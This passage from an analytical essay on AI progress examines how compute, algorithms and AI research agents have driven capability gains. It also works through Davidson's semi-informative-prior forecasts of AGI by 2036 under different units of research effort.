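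| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years early |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022, by expert forecasters | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years early |

Forecasters are still underestimating progress on software. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 closed half the gap to 24 hours, and Cotra wrote about the mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

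AI reached goals in games, writing and mathematics earlier than forecast, but was late with laundry and self-driving cars. Robots and cars also received plenty of money, which does not fit the idea that spending brings every goal forward. For the tasks that came early, the internet supplies huge numbers of examples or a computer can check the answer, so researchers could turn more computing power directly into better performance. Still, an early result may only mean that forecasters had overestimated how hard the problem was.

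### Compute, algorithms and people

Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find algorithms that make better use of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute rose about ten-million-fold. If each tenfold gain counts equally, compute supplied roughly 60% of the progress and algorithms 40%.

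That split assumes that a good algorithm helps a small model as much as a large one. The 2024 study had looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training small models with the innovations of those years removed, one at a time. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all the tested changes combined improved it about eightfold. Multiplying the separate gains gives almost 22-fold, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding other innovations from published work still left the total below a hundredfold, far short of 22,000-fold.

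Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. The LSTM, the design most language models used until 2017, reads a text one word at a time. The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced that year, processes all the words of a passage together. In the smallest comparison, the transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute. It needed 1/29 at a higher level of performance, and would have needed about 1/77 at the scale of the largest models of 2017.

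Extended to the scale of 2023, these results give a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the progress, again counting each tenfold gain equally. Both help much more when computing power is large, so a researcher still using 2012's computing power in 2023 would have gained very little from a decade of new algorithms.

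This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. The total also still falls short of 22,000. But Whitfill, whose work Gundlach and colleagues cite, also argues that the older estimate may be about ten times too large, because compute and efficiency rose together and the statistics could not fully separate them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the assumption of equal gains at every scale as a weakness in current data and calls for measurements of efficiency at several scales.

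If the gains do depend on scale, nobody can divide progress neatly into percentages for compute and algorithms, because each multiplies the effect of the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that, when labs' computing budgets stay fixed, new algorithms might then help a lab with a large budget far more than one with a small budget.

The contribution of researchers is even harder to isolate, because they find the algorithms and need computers to test them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives one way to combine researchers and computing into a total research input. If computing makes up two thirds of research spending, this total has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and three quarters of that growth comes from computing.

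AI Impacts also surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked some of them to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of one input. On average they thought that halving the fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort would have slowed it among the least. These are informed guesses, since the respondents never saw the alternative. They fit a lambda below 1, because with a lambda of 0.5, half the researchers would still have made 71% of the progress. Chan and colleagues think that a tenfold cut in researchers would slow AI dramatically, and a lambda of 0.5 implies that progress would slow by about two thirds.

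### Cheaper chips, a good idea or more effort

There are three rival explanations for why AI advanced so quickly. The first is that the surge of money and people sped it up. The second is that researchers found a method that kept improving with scale, and investors followed. The third is that chips became cheap enough, which would have happened anyway.

Cheaper chips explain the start of the surge well. AlexNet's basic ideas dated from the 1980s, and three people made them work once graphics cards and a large collection of labeled images were available. Japan's government had spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992, and DARPA had spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative over roughly the same period. Neither produced the reasoning machines its planners wanted. Both programs mostly backed systems of hand-written rules, but even if they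 had chosen neural networks, the computers of the time could not have trained large ones. These failures count against the view that money is enough, but they don't show whether the programs lacked the right method or powerful enough chips.

Cheaper chips account for much less of the growth in training compute after 2012. If spending on computing grows 3.7-fold a year and training compute grows fivefold, the price of computing must be falling by a factor of about 1.35 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for less than a fifth of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. With a constant budget, labs would have needed about 70 years of falling prices to get from AlexNet's compute to that of the largest models of 2025. The surge in spending also caused some of the fall in prices, because chipmakers designed new products for the AI labs.

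The best evidence of how much a good idea matters is the arrival of reasoning models. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, which followed the older method of using more text and more compute. It scored 138 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, had scored 143.

A comparison between companies supports the same conclusion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, its reasoning model, on about 2,000 Nvidia chips of a weakened type made for export. Meta had planned to own 350,000 of the full-strength version by the end of 2024. R1 scored 140 in January 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was not a reasoning model, scored 133 that April. Meta was behind despite having far more money and chips, because it was late to start training models to reason.

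A large budget helps a lab find the method first. Since October 2022, US export rules have limited the chips that Chinese labs can buy. Moonshot, one of the best Chinese labs, scored 157 with Kimi K3 in July 2026, a level that OpenAI had passed in March. This four-month delay may understate the effect of the chip limits, because Chinese labs can study what the leaders have already built, which makes their work easier, as it did for the countries that built atomic bombs after 1945. The scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, equal to two or three months of progress at the current pace.

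A fairer test would compare labs that have similar staff, know the same methods, differ only in compute and cannot copy one another, but no such group of labs exists. The next best evidence is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If so, the idea and the money were each worth much less without the other. An investor with $10 billion in 2010 would have had no method worth spending it on, and without investors the transformer would have been only a moderately better way to build small language models.

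### How many years the money saved

The table roughly estimates how long the progress made from 2012 to 2025 would have taken if slower spending had meant less compute. It assumes that a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. It also assumes that efficiency improved threefold a year, within the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s range of two to six. Compute grew fivefold a year, so the product grew fifteenfold. In the last column, algorithms also improve half as fast, threefold every two years, because researchers have fewer computers for experiments and the gains depend on scale.

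| Growth of training compute | Years needed, algorithms unaffected | Years needed, algorithms half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, as happened | 13 | – |
| Fivefold every two years | 18 | 26 |
| Only as fast as chips became cheaper | 25 | 41 |

On these assumptions, the extra spending brought the models of 2025 forward by between 5 and 28 years. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because it is hard to believe that companies would have kept their budgets flat for decades while the technology kept improving, as the last row assumes. Researchers with less compute would also have had more reason to look for efficient methods, and might have found reasoning models earlier in the sequence.

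The calculation cannot show how much sooner AI would have advanced with more money. Between 2012 and 2017, Google, Facebook and others employed many of the best researchers and could have afforded to train much larger models than they did. They had little reason to do so before the transformer, since LSTMs gained less from scale. A crash program in 2013 might have found the transformer sooner by trying more designs, as Scherer's model describes, but it would probably have spent most of its money enlarging the wrong ones.

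More recent progress is just as hard to attribute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits most of the gain to AI systems that do research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the speed-up came without extra effort, because reinforcement learning had made progress easier.

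## Whether AI systems that do research remove the limits

An AI company that wants more research done can now run more copies of its own software instead of hiring. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems match experts and cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands, so this would expand the research workforce on a scale that no past crash program has matched.

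Brooks's law holds partly because new employees need training. A company trains a model once, and every copy has the same skills, although each still needs the details of its project. Copies don't need six years of graduate school, so the scarce input becomes computer chips instead of scientists. A company can also shut copies down when the money runs out without ending anyone's career.

AI may also shorten steps that extra people cannot. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a researcher who works ten times faster is worth more than a team of ten. With a lambda of 0.5, ten times as many people make research only 3.2 times faster. If everyone reads, thinks and writes ten times faster, even steps that must be done in order take a tenth of the time, unless they depend on something besides that work.

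### What still takes time

AI systems that do research need computing power for experiments as well as for running themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

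Some experiments are also slow. A large training run can take three months or more. Suppose a project needs nine months of thinking and programming, then a three-month run. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 3.9 months instead of twelve. With the same speedup, a project that needs three months of thinking and a nine-month drug trial still takes 9.3 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics.

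A million copies of one model may produce much the same ideas, and parallel approaches help less when they share a weakness. Companies can give copies different instructions or use several models, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

People have to decide which results to trust. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue. In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

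### When one input runs short

Economists describe the balance between labor and computing with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labor (from people or AI), C is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1−a). When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the pace of research.

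The table shows what happens to research output if labor grows while compute stays the same. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Ten times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the output in every row. But if σ is 0.61, a company with a fixed number of chips can't triple its output, however many AI researchers it adds. Any duplicated work reduces the gain further. Published estimates of σ for AI research range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, so the evidence does not rule out any of these rows.

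### Cheap labor that can do only some of the work

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61 for a different purpose, applying it to research tasks, some of which AI can do and some only people can. The value comes from an economic model by Epoch AI, not from measurements of AI labs. The paper uses "compute" to mean the chips that run AI researchers, so its results leave out any shortage of chips for experiments.

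The paper separates efficiency, the amount of AI labor a chip supplies, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. This table applies the paper's formula to a lab whose human staff stays the same. It gives AI labor as the number of human researchers who would do the same amount of work, and research output compared with a lab without AI.

| AI labor for each human researcher | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
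|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |

Whether AI can do half of the research tasks or nearly all of them makes no difference when there is little AI labor, but the tasks left to people matter a great deal when AI labor is abundant.

For AI progress to keep accelerating with no new chips or staff, each doubling of the total research done so far must at least double both efficiency (the AI labor that the same chips supply) and capability (what the lab could achieve with unlimited AI labor). The paper's central estimate is that each doubling multiplies efficiency by 2.1 and capability by about 11, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, but the paper warns against reading this as a probability.

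The result also depends on what counts as research input. The estimate of 2.1 uses the growth in lab staff, about 2.4-fold a year. With the paper's figure of 3.2-fold growth for staff and computing combined, each doubling of research would multiply efficiency by only 1.7, and progress would eventually slow down.

### What AI agents could do in late 2026

A second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, compared with 25% for writing the code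 that runs finished models for users.

The time saved by an agent with a 46% success rate depends on how long its results take to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person redoes it whenever the agent fails. If checking takes half an hour, the average task takes the person 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

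Researchers at Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. In November Hong tested newer models, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, still short of the group's standard for employees. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes them poor replacements for human reviewers.

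These tests measure single tasks rather than the speed of a lab's whole research program. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this raises researchers' output. If they used to spend half their time on code, and σ between code and other work is 1, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Different assumptions about σ and the kind of code give factors between 2.3 and 3.1. But AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and if the new code is 1.8 times as long, the factor falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

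Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports are unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

METR's study of Anthropic looked at results and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when they include other labs' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up.

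### Proofs that took days

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the computer-checked proof that came with the result and the simpler versions that other researchers posted within days.

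These results are strong evidence that AI can do years of thinking in days, but weaker evidence about how long a typical open problem takes, because companies rarely announce runs that found nothing. They also provide little evidence about medicine. An AI system might design an HIV vaccine in three days, but researchers would still have to give it to thousands of volunteers and wait to see who became infected.

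AI research lies somewhere between the two. Programmers can test many ideas in minutes on a small model, but some good ideas show little benefit at that size. For example, the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale.

### How much faster AI progress could become

Chan and colleagues make a careful case that AI could greatly speed up AI research. They draw on estimates that each doubling of research effort has improved AI software by 1.2 to 1.9 doublings. If AI took over all AI research, those returns held and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

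They also note a strong reason for doubt, which is that the limited data suggest software improvements alone could not cause such an acceleration if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the labs knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

Making researchers faster can speed up progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on other inputs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that making every employee work four times faster would speed up AI progress only 1.75 times.

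Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from METR's doubling back to how fast the researchers would have to be. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, that takes four to nine times the labor. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labor. Continuing the trend would lead to AI far beyond human ability within a year, though Cotra calls this extrapolation naive.

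A lower σ changes the answer a good deal. If σ is 0.61, doubling the pace of algorithms takes about 7 times the labor, and making it 2.5 times as fast takes 30 times the labor. Tripling it is impossible without more compute. So if METR is right about Anthropic, either AI has already multiplied research labor enormously or labor replaces compute more easily than a σ of 0.61 implies.

Compute is also tripling every year, according to Kwa, and by one estimate of its importance this raises research input 1.6-fold a year even if labor stays the same. Forecasters have also been too cautious recently. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On this evidence, a doubling or tripling of the pace is quite plausible. A lasting tenfold increase is much less certain, because it depends on small experiments staying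 informative as models grow.

### Counting AI labor in researcher-years

Researcher-years were easy to count when people did all the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. The table shows four ways to count a year's work at a lab with 1,000 researchers. It uses that figure, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, and a lambda of 0.5.

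| What to count | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 |
| People, multiplied by how much faster each one works | 2,500 |
| People plus the time agents spend running | 4,100 |
| People a lab without AI would need for the same pace | 6,250 |

The last figure is the largest because hiring is an inefficient way to speed up research. With a lambda of 0.5, a lab needs 6.25 times as many people to work 2.5 times as fast. This calculation leaves out limits on compute, which might prevent the lab from reaching that pace however many people it hired.

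Running time is the easiest measure of an AI agent's work, but it counts a day of failure the same as a day that produces a discovery. Spending is also a poor measure, because prices are falling and the same dollar buys more work every month. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at list prices, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

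The most useful way to compare AI research with past research is to count the human researchers who would have made the same progress with the same compute. Labs could estimate this number by giving similar projects to teams with and without AI, though few researchers would now agree to work without it. Even then, an AI researcher-year may not equal a fixed number of human researcher-years. *Efficiency vs Capability* argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is right, a million AI researcher-years might help a great deal with problems AI can already handle but hardly at all with a problem that needs an idea AI cannot produce.

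## Counting chances of AGI by years or by effort

Some forecasts of AGI treat the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts, so the result depends on what counts as one attempt. In a 2021 forecast, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much work went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson calculated the probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

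### From past failures to a probability

The method divides the work into trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases gives the first trial a 50% chance. If each year is a trial, the founders of AI should, by this rule, have been 91% sure of success within ten years. Ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly, so Davidson kept the form of the rule but lowered the first year's chance to 1/300.

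This is like starting with 300 imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. Each real failure adds a trial without adding a success, so after n failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(300 + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(299 + n + m)

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Laplace's own rule would have given 20%.

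The long record of failure lowered the estimated yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who starts at 1/300 already expects to wait centuries. Davidson therefore argues that past failure alone cannot justify near certainty that AGI is far away.

### Years, researcher-years and compute

A forecaster can count effort instead of years. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years the field has ever used, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. Davidson rejected the simpler choice of one researcher-year per trial because, in a field that grows exponentially, it would put nearly all the chance of success within about twenty years.

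When a field grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of these trials. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth, the average for American research effort from 1930 to 2014, which gives about four trials a year. Growth of 11%, a figure that comes from the number of published AI papers, gives about ten. Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field with typical growth would have the same chance each year as before.

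A short formula gives almost exactly the same results. If AI research grows k times as fast as a typical field, each calendar year of AI research counts as k typical years. The 64 years of failure become 64k and the 16 remaining years become 16k, so the chance in 2021 was

16k/(299 + 80k)

If k is 1, the chance is 4.2%, the same as when counting by calendar years. With growth of 11% against 4.3%, k is 2.56 and the chance is about 8%. The chance stays below 20% however large k is, because faster steady growth adds past failures as well as future chances to succeed.

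A trial can also be a 1% rise in the most compute anyone has used to train a single AI system. This definition gave the highest central estimate in 2021, because computing was becoming cheaper and companies were spending more on it. The table shows Davidson's results and updates two of them to the end of 2026, assuming that nobody builds AGI before then and that AI research keeps growing by 11% a year.

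| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036, estimated in 2021 | Range in 2021 | Chance from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% | 2.6% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% | 5.1% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training compute | 15% | 2–25% | – |

The updated figures come from 10k/(299 + 80k), because 70 years have passed without success and 10 remain until the end of 2036. They are lower mostly because 2036 is closer. Over the next 16 years, until the end of 2042, the chances would be 4.2% and 7.9%, almost the same as Davidson's for the 16 years after 2020.

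The compute figure is harder to update because it averages several methods, some of which compare training with the computation in animal brains. Part of it is already out of date, since one of Davidson's two spending scenarios assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and GPT-4 passed that level by 2023. Davidson also assumed that five doublings of training compute are worth one doubling of total researcher-years. If compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, the field has run about 45 typical years' worth of trials in six years, and all of them have failed.

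### Why diminishing returns cancel out

Twice as many researchers rarely make twice as much progress, but under steady growth this is not a reason to count years instead of researcher-years.

Suppose progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power lambda, as in the idea production function. If the number grows by 11% a year, the total of past research, adjusted for diminishing returns, grows by lambda × 11%. In a typical field it grows by lambda × 4.3%. Dividing the first by the second gives

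k = (lambda × 11)/(lambda × 4.3) = 2.56

Davidson notes that lambda, which represents diminishing returns, drops out of the calculation because diminishing returns slow AI research but also slowed the technologies on which the starting chance of 1/300 is partly based. Phi, the exponent for how past progress affects new progress, drops out for the same reason if it is the same in every field.

Diminishing returns do matter if they are worse in AI than elsewhere. With a lambda of 0.4 in AI and 0.75 in a typical field, k falls to 1.36 and the 2021 chance to about 5%. The choice of a typical field can matter just as much. Davidson thinks smaller fields may grow faster than research as a whole, and 8.6% was about the fastest growth of any single field in the American data. Taking that rate as typical halves k and also lowers the 2021 chance to about 5%.

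### When growth suddenly speeds up

In a surge lambda no longer cancels out. Suppose AI research grew by 7% a year until the end of 2020 and by 30% a year afterward. Let the total of past research at the end of 2020, adjusted for diminishing returns, equal 1. If growth is continuous, the total after another t years is

R = 1 + (7/30) × (e^(0.3 × lambda × t) − 1)

In a typical field, the logarithm of this total rises by 0.043 × lambda a year. Dividing the logarithm of R by that amount converts the surge into typical years. The failures before 2021 amount to 104 typical years (64 × 7/4.3), whatever the value of lambda.

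| Step | Lambda of 1 | Lambda of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R at the end of 2036 | 29.1 | 3.3 |
| Typical years of progress, 2021–2036 | 78 | 56 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | 78/(299 + 104 + 78) = 16% | 56/(299 + 104 + 56) = 12% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 | 13% | 9% |

If growth had stayed at 7%, the 2021 chance would have been 6%. The surge therefore more than doubles it when lambda is 1 and doubles it when lambda is 0.5. (If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, the 2021 chances are about 15% and 11%.)

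Cumulative research responds slowly to a surge in the number of researchers. At the start of 2021 it is still growing by only 7% a year, even though the number of researchers is growing by 30%, because most researcher-years date from before the surge. With a lambda of 0.5, cumulative research takes longer to speed up because the extra researchers add less.

The real surge in staff has been smaller than in this example, though growth was already faster before it. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference grew by 23% a year from 2012 to 2025. If AI research grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 23% afterward, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now about 9% with a lambda of 1 and 8% with a lambda of 0.5. These figures count only people's work, and including the work of AI agents would raise them.

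### A limit on progress per year

Serial steps limit how fast a field can progress, however much effort grows. Even a low lambda sets no such limit, so a simple way to represent serial steps is to cap the progress a field can make in one calendar year and assume that any effort beyond the cap is wasted. The next table applies different caps to the surge from 7% to 30%.

| Most progress possible in one year | 2021 chance, lambda of 1 | 2021 chance, lambda of 0.5 |
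|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16.3% | 12.2% |
| 3 typical years | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 2 typical years | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 typical year | 4.2% | 4.2% |

A tighter cap moves the result toward the calendar figure, and the two are equal when a year of AI research can never achieve more than a typical year. Lambda also stops mattering. If the cap is two typical years of progress per year, the field reaches it within two years of the surge whether lambda is 1 or 0.5, and extra researchers add nothing after that.

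Someone who counts calendar years therefore assumes that a growing field can hardly move faster than a typical one. This assumption is hard to believe for mathematics and programming, where AI passed some milestones a decade or more earlier than experts had forecast. It is more plausible for skills that need testing in the physical world, such as driving or folding laundry. Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, but some of those, such as laboratory research, also depend on slow physical experiments.

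Davidson also tested a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. This makes success in the first decades much less likely and, if the chance of AGI within the first 100 years stays the same, success in later decades more likely. After about 50 years, the yearly chances in the two models differ by less than a factor of two. The model takes into account only that AGI does not exist yet, so it allows for the possibility that a single step remains. Someone who was sure that many long steps remained would get a much lower figure.

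### The best case for each unit

The best reason to count years is that some progress takes time, however many people work on it. Measured in Davidson's researcher-years, 1,000 people working for one year achieve as much as ten people working for a century. Few people would expect that, because the ten could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. With a lambda of 0.5, the ten achieve ten times as much as the thousand. Davidson acknowledges that the unit leaves out the benefits of spreading research over time.

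Years are also easier to count than effort, since estimates of how fast AI research has grown range from 3% to 21% a year. Most of the historical data behind the starting chance of 1/300 is already in years, so it needs no conversion.

The case for counting researcher-years is that a year in which almost nobody works on a problem is weak evidence of how hard it is. Counting calendar years gives 1957 the same weight as 2019, when about 22,400 people published AI research. If money and people can save any time, as they did for the atomic bomb and Apollo, AI had a much better chance of success in 2019 than in 1957.

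Compute is arguably the best unit where larger training runs have directly produced better models, as they often have since 2012. It has also grown faster than any other input. But reasoning models showed that a better method can matter more than a larger training run. Converting compute into a chance of AGI also takes more guesswork than converting the other two units.

Researcher-years are the better starting point if forecasters adjust for lambda in a surge and allow for some limit on yearly progress. Calendar years give a useful low estimate when a field is growing faster than usual.

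Forecasters can also combine the two units, adjusting the weight of each by how likely it made the absence of AGI so far. If each year is a trial, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 299/(299 + 70), or 81%. With researcher-years and a k of 2.56, it was 63%. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in both units should therefore now give years a weight of 56%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.7%.

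Davidson combined all three units in this way, with an initial weight of 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible. In 2021 this gave a central estimate of 8% and a range from 1% to 18%.

### The arbitrary first chance

The largest source of uncertainty is the starting chance, not the unit. The table gives Davidson's 2021 results for different values.

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, counting years | AGI by 2036, counting researcher-years |
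|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Going from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the calendar figure sixfold, while switching from years to researcher-years at 1/300 doesn't quite double it. Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other hard goals, and called all of these comparisons fairly weak. One comparison used 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Including only successes makes ambitious goals look easier than they are, although Davidson tried to allow for this. Another used notable mathematical conjectures, each with about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. Such conjectures are a doubtful guide to AGI, and AI has recently begun to solve them much faster.

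Reviewers of the forecast suggested other comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. These would probably imply a much lower starting chance. Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), also warns that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the result.

*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with the complaint that some mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to search for them. The 4.3% figure for typical growth is a good example, because doubling it removes most of the difference between counting years and counting researcher-years, even though it looks like a technical detail.

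A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* went further and called the method "useless", because research has no clear first trial to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials need not be real events. Dividing each year into months hardly changes the forecast if the chance per trial falls to match. The method depends instead on a view of how long AGI was likely to take before anyone had tried. This answers the complaint about trials, but people can still disagree widely about that view.

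A single percentage also doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the first has a good reason for the number. The figures for AGI are much closer to the second case.

### What AI can already do

By design, the method leaves out how capable AI has become. In 2021 this probably made its short-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were clearly far from AGI. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

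As of late 2026, the forecasts are probably too low because they leave out what AI can already do. A person isolated since 1956 would not know that AI can prove long-open conjectures in days or complete many research tasks without help, and would give the same probability of AGI if AI still could not recognize a cat.

The usual way to add such evidence is to multiply the odds. Suppose today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. The calendar figure of 2.6% then rises to 21%, and the researcher-year figure of 5.1% rises to 35%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and people who study AI disagree about how large it should be. Any factor much above two changes the forecast more than switching from years to researcher-years does.

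The online version of Davidson's forecast still gives the 2021 figures. Its publisher, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has added a note that some of the content may be outdated.
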